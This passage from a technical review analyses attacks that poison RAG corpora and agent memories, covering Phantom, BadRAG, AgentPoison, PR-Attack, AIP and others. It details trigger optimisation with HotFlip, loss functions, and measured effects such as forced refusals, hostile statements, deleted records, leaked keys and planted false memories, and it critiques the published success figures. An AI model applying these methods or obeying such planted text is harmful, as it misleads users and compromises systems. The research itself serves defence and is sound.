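Text A does what the attacker wants. Text B also appears for all three Lisbon queries, but it has two false activations. Text C has the best loss of the three, but the retriever never returns it. The loss measures only the gap between the two averages, while retrieval depends on the threshold set by the clean documents. An attacker therefore needs either a gap wide enough to contain most thresholds or a copy of the corpus to test on.

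If the retriever scores by inner product, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=-\langle \mu_t-\mu_0,\ E_D(p)\rangle$$

Here μ₀ is the average vector of the ordinary queries, and μ_t is the average vector of the same queries with the trigger added. The difference μ_t − μ₀ shows how the trigger moves a query on average, and the attacker looks for a text whose vector points in that direction. If the trigger barely moves the query, the attacker has little difference to exploit.

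Phantom defines a trigger word as viable if some document vector scores above the threshold for every query containing the word and below it for every query without the word. If the threshold were the same for all queries, a flat boundary would separate the two groups of query vectors. To test how often words meet this condition, Phantom took 198 words from MS MARCO queries, with 50 queries that contained each word and 50 that did not. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, so this test could not distinguish good triggers from bad ones. The distance between the two groups' average vectors predicted reasonably well whether the attack worked, particularly when that distance was very large or very small.

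Roughly half of the 198 words were not viable, even though a word counted as viable if the attack succeeded more than once. One likely reason is that a suitable vector can exist even when there is no text that the encoder would map to it. The success rates for a handful of brand names are therefore not a reliable estimate for any word an attacker might choose.

### Finding the tokens

The loss measures how well a text works, but the attacker still has to find a text with a low loss. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot adjust the text smoothly, and there are too many possible changes to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 128-token passage has about 3.8 million single-token replacements.

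Phantom narrows these down with HotFlip, which the white-box version of PoisonedRAG also uses. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the method as a way to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. It needs one forward pass through the model, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change at each position. For a retriever, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

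$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}$$

where e_a and e_b are the vectors that represent the two tokens at the model's input. As a toy example, let these vectors have two numbers each, let the current token be (0.1, 0.3), and let the gradient at its position be (0.2, −0.5). Replacing it with "beach" at (0.4, 0.9) has an estimated effect of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.24. For "tram" at (−0.5, 0.4) the estimate is −0.17, and for "invoice" at (0.9, 0.2) it is +0.21. The attacker wants a lower loss, so "beach" is the best candidate. A gradient is accurate only for small changes and swapping a whole token is a large one, so a careful search computes the true loss for the most promising candidates before choosing. It then moves to another position and repeats the process.

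When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to keep roughly the same meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Phantom can search without such rules because the retrieval part of a poisoned document does not have to mean anything. The resulting text is jumbled, as in PoisonedRAG. According to *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, easily distinguishes documents made with HotFlip from normal ones.

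### Why repeating the word did not work

In the BM25 example, three mentions of "Lisbon" were enough to get the planted page past the threshold. Phantom tested an equivalent approach on Contriever, a dense retriever, with documents that repeated the trigger and ended with the command. For the triggers "Xbox", "Netflix" and "LeBron James", Contriever never ranked such a document in the top five.

Their explanation is that a well-trained dense retriever responds to the meaning of the whole query. A question about the price of an Xbox has a vector close to those of passages about console prices, and a corpus of 8 million passages contains many of them. A text that only repeats "Xbox" is on topic but matches no particular question about the Xbox. The optimised text has to score well whatever else the query contains.

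Making a document respond to a chosen word takes a fairly long string. With "Xbox" as the trigger, the document missed 82.3% of the queries when the attacker optimised 32 tokens, 56% with 64, 4% with 128 and none with 256, though 256 tokens take twice as long to optimise as 128. Making more than eight passes over the text didn't improve the results further.

The string also transfers poorly to retrievers it wasn't optimised for. In Phantom's tests, a document optimised for Contriever reached the top five for only 16% of queries on a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, and for none on two other dense retrievers, DPR and ANCE. Changing the corpus mattered much less. A document optimised with MS MARCO queries reached the top five every time in a test on Natural Questions.

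### What Phantom achieved

For the main tests, the developers planted one document among the more than 8 million passages of MS MARCO and had Contriever return the top five results. They tested each trigger with 25 real queries that already contained the word, and averaged three runs. Missed activations ranged from 0% for "Spotify" to 10.7% for "Xbox". Using 75 queries instead of 25 changed the rates by only a few percentage points.

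The developers tested two main goals, each with three triggers. One goal was to make the generator refuse to answer, and the other was to make it express hatred of the company, product or person named in the query. The table averages the results across the three triggers for each goal.

| Generator | Refusals, no attack | Refusals, with Phantom | Hostile statements, with Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
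| Gemma-2B | 51.1% | 90.7% | 86.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.9% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 54.6% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 83.1% | 89.8% |

For individual triggers, refusals ranged from 67 to 100% under attack. These figures need to be compared with the rates without an attack, because the two Gemma models already refused about half of the questions on a clean corpus. In the weakest case, Gemma-7B with "Spotify", the attack raised refusals only from 57.3% to 66.7%. With "iPhone" and Gemma-2B, the retriever returned the planted document in 68 of 75 trials, but 70 refusals were counted as successes, so at least two of them cannot have come from that document.

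The hostile statements are better evidence of control. No generator produced them on the clean corpus, but with Phantom the rate was 80 to 96% for every trigger and generator. The plain command was enough for Gemma-2B and Llama 3, while Vicuna and Gemma-7B needed the extra string, which raised their average success by 38 to 39 percentage points. Llama 3 had the highest rate, but it often answered the question properly after producing the hostile sentence, so a "success" does not always mean that the user lost the answer.

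Goals that conflict more directly with a model's safety training were harder to reach. With "BMW" as the trigger and a longer search, Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of trials and Llama 3 made death threats in 28%. Neither did so without the optimised string. In another test, where Llama 3 had access to an email function, the planted document caused it to send an unrequested message in 64% of trials.

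An attacker who doesn't know the generator succeeds less often. Without a string fitted to the model, the command to refuse worked on 51 to 68% of queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 to 25% with GPT-4. Refusal rates on a clean corpus were not reported for these two models, so some of these refusals may not be due to the attack. All the generators in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers also tried the attack on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX in its default configuration, with a Mistral 7B generator. They did not know which retriever it used and optimised the document for Contriever. In a collection of gaming articles, the planted file was the top result for questions containing "Xbox", and the generator produced the hostile statement. In a collection of about 50,000 Enron emails, a question containing "credit" made the system print the retrieved emails in full. The attack can therefore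 work on a finished product, but the researchers tried only a few questions and gave no success rate. Both collections were far smaller than MS MARCO, which may have made it easier for the document to reach the top four on an unfamiliar retriever.

### Whether Phantom's document stays dormant

The retrieval measure in all of these tests counts only missed activations. Neither the main results nor the appendices report how often the retriever returns a planted document when the trigger is absent (a false activation), even though the loss was designed to prevent this. The results "without attack" don't provide that rate either, because they measure the generator's output on a clean corpus, which contains no planted documents.

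The direct evidence is a single example from Chat with RTX. A question asking for finance tips without the word "credit" did not retrieve the planted file, while a similar question with the word did. This is the right comparison, but testing several hundred such pairs would have shown how often the file is retrieved without the word and how often it is missed with it.

The document would probably stay dormant for most ordinary MS MARCO queries, because it competes with millions of clean passages. It is less certain to stay dormant for queries close to the trigger. A question about a PlayStation, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with a question about an Xbox. The loss penalizes similarity to trigger-free queries, but it averages the penalty over all of them, and few queries in a general sample concern games consoles. High similarity to those few would hardly change the average.

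### BadRAG's contrastive loss

The attack that Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, developed in the same period penalises such outliers more heavily. It assumes white-box access to the retriever and none to the generator. For a query q and trigger τ, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=-\log\frac{\exp s(q\oplus\tau,p)}{\exp s(q\oplus\tau,p)+\sum_i \exp s(q_i,p)}$$

averaged over the queries q. The fraction compares the passage's score on the triggered query with its scores on trigger-free queries qᵢ. It approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the triggered query scores far above all the others. Researchers train many dense retrievers by adjusting the model to reduce a loss of this form, called contrastive. BadRAG leaves the model alone and adjusts the passage.

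The exponentials in BadRAG's loss make one high score count for more than several moderate ones. Suppose two passages both score 7 on the triggered query. On three trigger-free queries, the first passage scores 3.5 each time, and the second scores 1, 1 and 8.5. Phantom's loss is −3.5 for both because their average trigger-free scores are equal. BadRAG's loss is 0.09 for the first passage and 1.70 for the second, whose score of 8.5 risks a false activation. The effect is strong only if scores are spread widely. If all these scores were a tenth as large, BadRAG's loss would be almost the same for both passages.

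This still does not guarantee that the document stays dormant for queries on neighbouring subjects, because the sum covers only the trigger-free queries that the attacker includes, which may omit those subjects.

### A group of words in place of a topic

Retrievers have no built-in way to single out questions about a topic such as the Republican Party, so Xue and colleagues approximate the topic with a list of words and names that are common in writing about it, taken from news sites or Wikipedia. The list includes "Donald Trump" and "red states". Any query containing one of the terms is supposed to activate the attack.

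A single passage struggles to cover such a list, because the terms move a query's vector in different directions. One passage per term would work but would require many insertions. BadRAG's compromise has three steps:

1. The attacker optimises a separate passage for each term.
2. A clustering method, k-means, sorts these passages into a small number of groups with similar vectors.
3. For each group, the attacker starts from the passage at its centre and optimises it again, this time for all the group's terms together.

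With the grouping, ten planted passages reached 98.2% of triggered Natural Questions queries, compared with 29.6% for ten passages optimised without it. Even 200 ungrouped passages reached only about 72%.

BadRAG targets a list of terms, so it covers a topic only as well as the list does. A question about the party's tax plans that uses none of the listed terms is on topic but falls outside the tested condition. The condition also includes off-topic questions, such as one that mentions a red state only to ask about its weather.

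### What the 98.2% measures

The 98.2% in BadRAG's abstract is a retrieval rate, meaning that Contriever ranked a planted passage first for 98.2% of the triggered queries from Natural Questions. Xue and colleagues call it an attack success rate when they compare the two ways of building passages, but it does not measure whether the passage affected the answer.

The abstract also says that the ten passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, but this is wrong for Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million passages, so ten are about 0.0004%. The 0.04% figure fits SQuAD, another question-answering dataset in the tests, which has 23,215 passages. The attacker therefore needed to poison only about a hundredth as large a share of Natural Questions as the abstract suggests.

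Xue and colleagues measured false activations, which Phantom's developers did not. The table shows the share of queries with and without a trigger for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: with / without | MS MARCO: with / without | SQuAD: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% / 0.43% | 99.1% / 0.12% | 100% / 0.54% |
| DPR | 16.9% / 0.11% | 35.7% / 0.29% | 42.9% / 0.11% |
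| ANCE | 74.9% / 0.18% | 29.6% / 0.09% | 81.5% / 0.35% |

The results for DPR and ANCE are much weaker than the headline result, even though the attacker had white-box access to both. With DPR on Natural Questions, the attack missed five out of six triggered queries.

The false activation rates are low everywhere, and with Contriever they stay below 2% even in the top 50, but they matter more when the topic is rare. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 questions a day and 50 of them contain a trigger. At the Natural Questions rates for Contriever, the planted passages would be retrieved for all 50 and for about 43 of the other 9,950. Nearly half of all activations would be false, and each false one would give someone a chance to notice a passage that doesn't belong.

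Two features of the test probably make the passages look more selective than they would be in use. First, BadRAG created the triggered queries for these datasets by inserting trigger terms at random into existing questions. A question about a film with a politician's name inserted has far fewer good matches among the clean passages than a natural question about the politician. Second, the trigger-free queries were the ordinary ones in each dataset, most of which have nothing to do with the Republican Party. BadRAG gives the example of a question about Trump's immigration policy that activates the passages and one about Biden's that does not, but it reports no rate for pairs like that.

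### BadRAG's effect on the answers

The tests with generators come closest to measuring an attack success rate. To make the generator refuse, the planted passage presents all the retrieved text as private, which activates the model's training to protect personal information. On triggered Natural Questions queries, GPT-4 refused 74.6% of the time, LLaMA-2 82.9% and Claude 3 99.5%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. A plain instruction to disregard the context produced refusals only 2.4% of the time. Claude 3's high rate is consistent with the finding by Shafran and colleagues that safer models are often easier to block.

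To influence opinions, BadRAG uses real articles that are accurate but one-sided. The team had ChatGPT write 300 open-ended queries on each subject, which are more natural than the queries with inserted terms. The share of GPT-4's answers that were negative rose from 0.2% to 72% for Donald Trump, from 3% to 79% for TikTok, and from zero to about 30% for queries about "Chinese". Openly hostile passages written for the attack had much less effect, with 4% negative answers on Trump.

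ChatGPT also scored the answers from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative, so a slightly critical answer counted the same as an attack on the subject. The results therefore show that selected facts can tilt most answers on a subject, but not by how much.

These are all the developers' own results; Zhang and colleagues have since tested poisoning attacks on RAG independently.

### Covering questions the attacker has not seen

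A topic attack is useful only if it works on wordings that the attacker did not optimise for. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tests this with an attacker who wants a particular text, such as a negative review of Harry Potter, to appear for queries about Potter in general. The paper uses half of the available queries on a concept to craft the passages and the other half to test them. On six of nine retrievers, ten passages in a corpus of 8.8 million were enough to reach the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over concepts. Ten passages worked better than five or one, which fits BadRAG's finding that a topic is usually too broad for a single text to cover.

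*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims to make answers to many different questions about a debated topic, such as binge-watching, lean for or against it. The attacker edits low-ranking documents that already argue for the desired side, rather than writing false ones, so that the retriever returns them more often.

A language model first lists the points that matter most across the topic's questions and adds the missing ones to the document. It may change only about a fifth of the text and must keep the meaning and the document's position in the debate. The attack then adds a string of ten tokens, found with gradients from a public ranking model, that raises the document's average relevance to the questions. Gong and colleagues call this string a trigger, but it is part of the document, and the user does not need to type anything special. With the full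 attack, the share of top-three places held by documents on the desired side rose by 27 percentage points, compared with 8 without the string and 17 without the edits.

The main test used more than 80 controversial topics from ProCon.org, with up to 40 questions and five edited documents per topic. The attacker had no access to the parameters of the retriever or the generator. A language model scored each answer as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting, and the team measured how much the scores changed after the attack.

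Gong and colleagues put the average shift at about 0.5. That overstates the effect, because repeated answers to controversial questions differed by 0.21 to 0.25 even without an attack. Subtracting this variation leaves a shift of 0.18 to 0.26 across three retrievers and two generators. A shift of 0.25 is equivalent to moving one answer in four by a single step, such as from neutral to supporting. The measure also uses absolute differences, so it counts shifts away from the attacker's side as well as toward it.

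A small user study suggests that such shifts can affect readers. Fifty-four students asked a system about two topics and then rated their own views from 0 to 1. Half of them used a poisoned version that favoured people becoming vegetarian and opposed space colonisation. Average support for people becoming vegetarian was 0.61 in the poisoned group and 0.45 in the other group. For space colonisation, it was 0.59 in the poisoned group and 0.76 in the other. With 27 people in each group and no report of their views beforehand, some of the difference may have existed before the experiment.

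The attack also depends on how similar the questions in a topic are. The ProCon.org questions on a topic are fairly similar because they concern the same debate. In another test, Gong and colleagues grouped MS MARCO queries into 29 looser topics and tried to promote a low-ranking passage for each, this time with access to the ranking model's parameters. The passage rose for 99% of the queries, by an average of 521 places, but reached the top 50 for only 18%, so a generator that reads three or five documents would seldom have received it.

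Topic-FlipRAG does not aim for dormancy. Its objective rewards relevance to the topic's questions without penalizing relevance to other questions, and the team never ran off-topic queries against the poisoned corpus. The edited document on vegetarianism might well appear for questions about cholesterol or farm emissions. An attacker may not mind, because the document reads like an ordinary argument and would look much less out of place there than a string of HotFlip tokens.

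## What changes when the attacker also supplies the trigger?

Phantom relies on words that people already type. An attacker who uses an artificial string must also get it into the query, but then controls part of the query as well as the document. In the company wiki, the attacker could plant a page that matches an odd code and find a way to attach that code to a colleague's question, instead of needing a page that matches every question about Lisbon.

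### An empty region for the poisoned entries

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents, which are language models that plan steps and carry them out with tools. Such an agent keeps a memory of key-value pairs, where the key is an earlier query and the value is the solution or action that followed. For a new query, the retriever finds the most similar keys, and the model uses those pairs as examples of what to do. A single encoder E turns both queries and keys into vectors.

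The attacker adds pairs whose keys are ordinary queries with the trigger x inserted and whose values encourage a harmful action. The attacker then searches for the trigger that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}(x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{tar}(x)\le\eta_{tar},\ \ \mathcal{L}_{coh}(x)\le\eta_{coh}$$

The first two terms describe where queries land once they contain the trigger:

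$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{cpt}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert$$

Q is a sample of ordinary queries, c₁ to c_N are the centres of clusters of ordinary keys, and Ē(x) is the average vector of the triggered queries. The uniqueness term L_uni falls as triggered queries move away from the ordinary keys, and the compactness term L_cpt falls as triggered queries move closer to one another.

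The target term L_tar is the negative of the average probability that the model takes the harmful action, so it is never positive. Chen and colleagues list its upper limit as 0.8, which every trigger would meet, so they presumably mean that the probability must be at least 0.8. The coherence term L_coh measures how unpredictable the triggered query is to GPT-2, a small language model, and limiting it keeps the trigger readable.

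A toy example shows why the attacker needs both position terms. Suppose vectors have two numbers, ordinary keys cluster around (0, 0) and (0, 6), and the retriever picks the nearest entries. One trigger moves three test queries to (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). Another moves them to (5, −3), (5, 3) and (5, 9). The second trigger moves the queries further from the ordinary clusters (7.3 on average, against 5.0) but also scatters them, so their average distance from their own centre is 4.0, against 0.7 for the first. With λ = 1, the first trigger has the better loss, −4.4 against −3.3. If the attacker places a poisoned key at the centre of the triggered queries, the first trigger puts every query within 1.0 of that key and about 4.5 or more from any ordinary cluster. With the second trigger, the query at (5, −3) is 6.0 from the poisoned key but 5.8 from an ordinary cluster, so the attack fails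 for that query.

An otherwise empty region helps the attacker in two ways. Triggered queries have few clean entries nearby, so the threshold set by the k-th best clean entry is low. Ordinary queries are far from the poisoned entries and have many clean ones nearby, so the poisoned entries stay dormant. When Chen and colleagues removed the uniqueness term, the retrieval rate fell from 80% to 57% for one agent and from 66% to 26% for another, and accuracy on ordinary tasks also fell. Removing the compactness term lowered the retrieval rates less, to 63% and 39%.

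The attacker starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time, using HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist replacements and discarding those that read badly or make the harmful action less likely. The search requires white-box access to the encoder.

### What AgentPoison achieved

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records. The harmful outcomes were, respectively, a dangerous change of course after a sudden stop, a wrong or unhelpful answer, and deleted data. The table averages their results over two generators and two retrievers.

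| Agent | Entries in memory | Planted entries | Retrieval rate | End-to-end success | Accuracy without trigger, before → after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 81.2% | 57.5% | 87.7% → 87.4% |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 63.8% | 68.5% | 56.2% → 54.5% |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 (0.29%) | 98.4% | 61.6% | 53.8% → 55.8% |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate above 80% on each agent with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. The 80% figure matches the retrieval rate, which averages 81.2% over all the tests but is well below 80% for ReAct. End-to-end success averages 62.6%. For EHRAgent, the poisoning rate is nearly three times the stated limit. Their retrieval measure is strict, however, because it counts a query as a success only if every entry the retriever returns is poisoned.

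The end-to-end results for ReAct probably overstate the attack's effect, because an agent can give wrong answers even when it isn't attacked. In one configuration, a competing attack called BadChain filled the retrieved examples with poison for only 1.2% of queries and never produced the intended reasoning step, yet it scored 45.1% on end-to-end success. The same agent answered 49% of questions incorrectly without any attack.

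Accuracy without the trigger is the closest measure of dormancy in these tests. It barely changed on average, though it dropped by 4 points in one ReAct configuration. This evidence is indirect because the retriever could return a poisoned entry for an ordinary query without changing the answer. Chen and colleagues report no false activation rate.

Small changes to the trigger can cause missed activations. Inserting three random letters lowered the driving agent's retrieval rate from 80% to 47%, so whoever delivers the trigger has to keep it fairly intact.

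Chen and colleagues do not say who would supply the trigger. The driving agent's queries consist largely of numbers describing the traffic scene, so an attacker would have to tamper with the software that writes them, and someone with that access could probably cause a crash more directly. The health-records agent is a more plausible target, because a user who may ask questions but not delete records could type the trigger and get the agent to delete them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose attack also needs an optimised trigger, suggests that an attacker could instead hide the trigger in a web page, email or shared document, so that it enters the agent's context when a user asks for a summary.

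### Triggers in borrowed prompts

Some users take their prompts from other people, which lets an attacker supply part of the query. In *PR-Attack*, Jiao, Wang and Yang (2025) consider a dishonest prompt provider who can also add one text to the corpus for each target question. In their example, the question is what caused an earthquake. The provider normally leaves the trigger off, and the system correctly answers that tectonic plates moved. Shortly after an earthquake, the provider switches the trigger on, and the system answers that nuclear testing was the cause.

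For each question q, the attack looks for a planted text Γ and a prompt θ that minimise

$$-\log p(a_{\text{wrong}}\mid q,T,x,\theta)\;-\;\log p(a_{\text{right}}\mid q,T,\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(q,\Gamma)$$

T is the set of retrieved texts and x is the trigger. The first term rewards the wrong answer when the trigger is present, the second rewards the right answer when it is absent, and the third helps the planted text reach the generator.

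The retriever compares only the question with the corpus, so it can return the planted text for its target question whether the trigger is on or off. Only the text's effect on the answer is dormant. An administrator who checked the retrieved texts while the trigger was off could therefore find the planted one.

Jiao and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the three datasets used for PoisonedRAG. The attack succeeded on 91 to 100% of questions with the trigger on. With the trigger off, the models answered 84 to 97% correctly, compared with 62 to 92% for the same systems without an attack. Accuracy probably improved because the objective trains the prompt to produce correct answers to its target questions, so the improvement may not extend to other questions.

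Both parts of the attack contribute. PoisonedRAG with one text reached 51 to 86%. An attack on the prompt alone reached 66 to 88% on two of the models but only 8 to 53% on the other four.

Jiao and colleagues cite public prompt marketplaces as evidence that the attack is practical. But their prompt includes 15 "soft" tokens, which are vectors adjusted by gradient descent rather than words, so a buyer could not paste them into an ordinary chat window. The provider also has to control the prompt after the sale to switch the trigger on at the right moment. A company that runs the prompt as an ongoing service fits these requirements better than a marketplace seller does.

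*AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary text as the trigger. The attacker publishes a helpful-looking instruction template, such as one that asks for affordable medicines, on a site like GitHub or Reddit, and users add it to their own questions. The template and five planted documents share a short phrase that reads naturally but is rare in the corpus. The attack is designed to activate only when a question includes the template and concerns a target concept, such as parasitic infections. Someone who uses the template to ask about kidney disease should get a normal answer.

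The attacker improves the template and the documents together with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best versions, combines them and swaps in synonyms. It maximises

$$\lambda_1 f_1-\lambda_2 f_2+\lambda_3 f_3$$

f₁ is the planted documents' similarity to target questions with the template attached, f₂ is the clean documents' similarity to the same questions, and f₃ is the clean documents' similarity to other questions with the template attached. The formula does not directly penalise planted documents for being similar to those other questions. It encourages dormancy only by raising the clean documents' scores on those questions, which raises the threshold.

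The attack succeeded on 95% of target questions in a medical collection, 92% in a collection about Amazon products and 94% in one about films. Accuracy on other questions was 40 to 60% with the template, about 9 points higher on average than before the attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the test before the attack used a few keywords instead of a template. Testing a clean template would have shown whether the planted documents did any harm. The medical results for individual templates are all close to multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 test questions per template, so one question would change the rate by nearly five points.

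Small changes in wording sometimes prevented the attack from activating. It could fail if a user wrote about a parasite "issue" instead of an "infection", and changing five words of the template reduced its success rate from 95% to 76%. Chaturvedi and colleagues attached the template to every target question they tested. Without the template, a question about parasites might well still retrieve a planted document recommending a drug for them.

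Of the three attacks, AIP has the most believable way of delivering the trigger, since users adopt the template voluntarily and can read it without noticing anything wrong. The attacker still needs the template and the documents to be in the same system. A popular template could spread to thousands of systems, but perhaps few of them search a corpus the attacker can edit.

### The cost of a second point of access

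An artificial string in an empty region of the embedding space can make false activation much rarer, since ordinary users will not type it and their questions will not land near it. By comparison, nearly half of the activations were false in the earlier example based on BadRAG's rates. The attacker can also choose when to use the string.

Researchers calculate the attack success rate only on queries that already contain the trigger, so it doesn't account for how often users include the trigger. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a medical assistant about parasites use the attacker's template. A 95% success rate then means that the attack changes 1.9% of the answers about parasites. If nobody uses the template, the attack has no effect, even though its published success rate is 95%.

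An attacker who can add text to a query may not need a poisoned corpus, because they can try to instruct the model in that text. Poisoning the corpus helps when people will inspect the added text. AIP's template makes no false claim about any drug, so a careful user has little reason to reject it. The false claims are in documents the user may never open. The advantage is smaller for an attacker who already controls the whole prompt, as in PR-Attack.

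### When ordinary questions are enough

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues study an attack that doesn't require the attacker to alter the query. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing something else. Many earlier tests gave that material directly to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues instead start with a natural question and a collection of real documents, so the planted text has to be retrieved before the model can read it.

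The text consists of the hidden instructions and a short prefix, which is called a trigger although, as in Topic-FlipRAG, it is part of the document. To find the prefix, the attacker samples many candidates, measures how close the text with each one is to the target question, and samples the next batch from the tokens that brought it closer. The attacker needs only the vectors that an embedding service returns, not the model's parameters. With one commercial service, the search cost about $0.21 per question.

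The experiments used 11 standard collections, with 100 questions from each and one planted text per question. Without a prefix, the retriever never returned the planted text in its top five. A prefix of five to ten tokens raised the retrieval rate to nearly 100% on seven collections. On the harder MS MARCO and ArguAna collections, about 15 tokens usually raised it above 80%. The attack nearly always succeeded on eight embedding models when the attacker optimised the prefix for the model in use, but prefixes often failed on a different family of models.

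Success depended on the same threshold as before, the similarity between the question and the fifth-best clean document. The size of the collection did not predict success. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for successful attacks and was as high as 0.82 for failures. The result is compatible with *SilentRetrieval*'s finding that a growing corpus protects against poisoning, because adding documents helps when some of them are close to the target question.

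In the best-known result, from a test on a collection of Enron emails, one planted email caused a team of agents running on GPT-4o to execute the attacker's code and leak private login keys in 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent did this in only 2 to 4% of trials. Chang, Bao and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code never receives the email itself and accepts the code because it comes from another agent. Replacing the optimised prefix with a plain copy of the question still put the email in the top five results every time, and the attack then succeeded in 56% of trials.

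An attacker who can predict users' ordinary questions can reach them through those questions, but gives up control over who activates the document and when. The study does not measure whether other questions also retrieve the planted texts, since its retrieval rate counts only the target questions.

### Memories that take effect later

If an assistant has long-term memory, the attacker may not need to write to that memory directly or be present when the attack takes effect. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) plant a passage in a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. It causes the assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The document is gone by the next conversation, but the memory remains and can influence the assistant when a related subject comes up.

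The attack works only if the assistant saves the memory, the retriever returns it in a later session, and the model acts on it. Whether the memory is saved depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. To improve the chance of retrieval, the attacker can reword the memory to raise its average similarity to likely future questions.

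Pulipaka and colleagues compared later queries that were related to the memory with queries that were not. In the tests aimed at conversational behaviour, the full attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9% of cases with related queries and 0.0 to 1.0% with unrelated ones. This is clear evidence that activation is delayed and depends on the query, which the user supplies without knowing its effect. Unrelated queries are an easy test of dormancy, however. The rewording step rewards similarity to the target questions without penalising similarity to neighbouring subjects, so a false memory about a drinks brand might also surface when the user plans a dinner.

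Many memory systems summarise conversations before saving them, which creates another problem for an attacker-supplied trigger. The summary may drop a strange string or separate it from the harmful claim. Wang and colleagues therefore optimise the trigger to resemble a name, which summaries tend to preserve, and write a sentence in which the name and the claim depend on each other. Two further terms in the optimisation gather triggered texts into a tight cluster and keep it away from ordinary texts, much as in AgentPoison. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 95% with the trigger, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary queries.

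The attacker here can only talk to the agent or leave material for it to read. If a team shares a workplace assistant's memory, one member could plant the poisoned entry through messages to the assistant and later post the trigger in the shared channel. Both steps use the same access, so an artificial trigger is more practical here than in a search system that users query separately.

*MemVenom* (2026) extends the approach to web agents whose memories include images. The agent often recalled the poisoned entries when the trigger was in view, even when there were only a few, but rarely did otherwise. An adapted version of an older corpus-poisoning attack also raised recall of poisoned entries when no trigger was present.

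## Are lexical or dense retrievers easier to poison, and does combining them help?

Most of the attacks described so far target dense retrievers. Whether a lexical retriever would be safer depends on the activation condition. An attacker who wants one document to appear for every question has a far better chance against a dense retriever than against BM25. An attacker who knows the question can easily get past both by copying it into the document, because the copy matches almost perfectly under either method. If the trigger is a single word, success against BM25 depends on how much of the query's total weight that word carries. Combining the two methods in a hybrid retriever mainly stops documents that score well under only one of them, and an attacker who expects a hybrid can write a document that scores well under both.

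### Documents meant for every question

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, measured the gap under the broadest condition. Their attacker has a sample Q of users' questions and looks for the passage with the highest average score on them:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\langle E_Q(q),E_D(a')\rangle$$

The search takes a passage from the corpus, limits it to 50 tokens and tries HotFlip token replacements for 5,000 steps. To make several passages, the attacker groups questions with similar vectors and optimises one passage for each group. Unlike Phantom's loss, this objective does not penalise similarity to any query, so the passages can be retrieved for many queries instead of staying dormant.

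Zhong and colleagues tested the passages on questions the attacker had not seen, and counted a success whenever at least one planted passage reached the top 20. Against Contriever, a single passage among 2.6 million succeeded on 84.2% of Natural Questions queries, and 50 passages succeeded on 99.4%. The same 50 passages also succeeded on 94.1% of queries in a financial collection and 69.6% in a collection of arguments, although they were not made for either collection.

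The team then optimised 50 passages directly against BM25, and the success rate was 0%. It was also 0% when BM25 ranked the passages made for Contriever. Both attacks failed because BM25 gives almost no weight to the common words that many questions share. The optimisation produced passages that repeated one word, such as "what", 50 times, but because of saturation, each repetition added less to an already small score. To rank highly for every question, a passage would need the rare words of every question. Those words do not fit in 50 tokens, and BM25 gives each mention less weight in a longer passage.

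The 84.2% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the original Contriever was an unusually weak retriever. Its developers trained it without labelled pairs of questions and answers. Against DPR, which was trained on such pairs, one passage reached no queries and 50 passages reached 18.8% of queries. Against ANCE, 50 passages reached 34.3%. The attacker needed 500 passages to succeed on at least half of the queries with every dense retriever tested.

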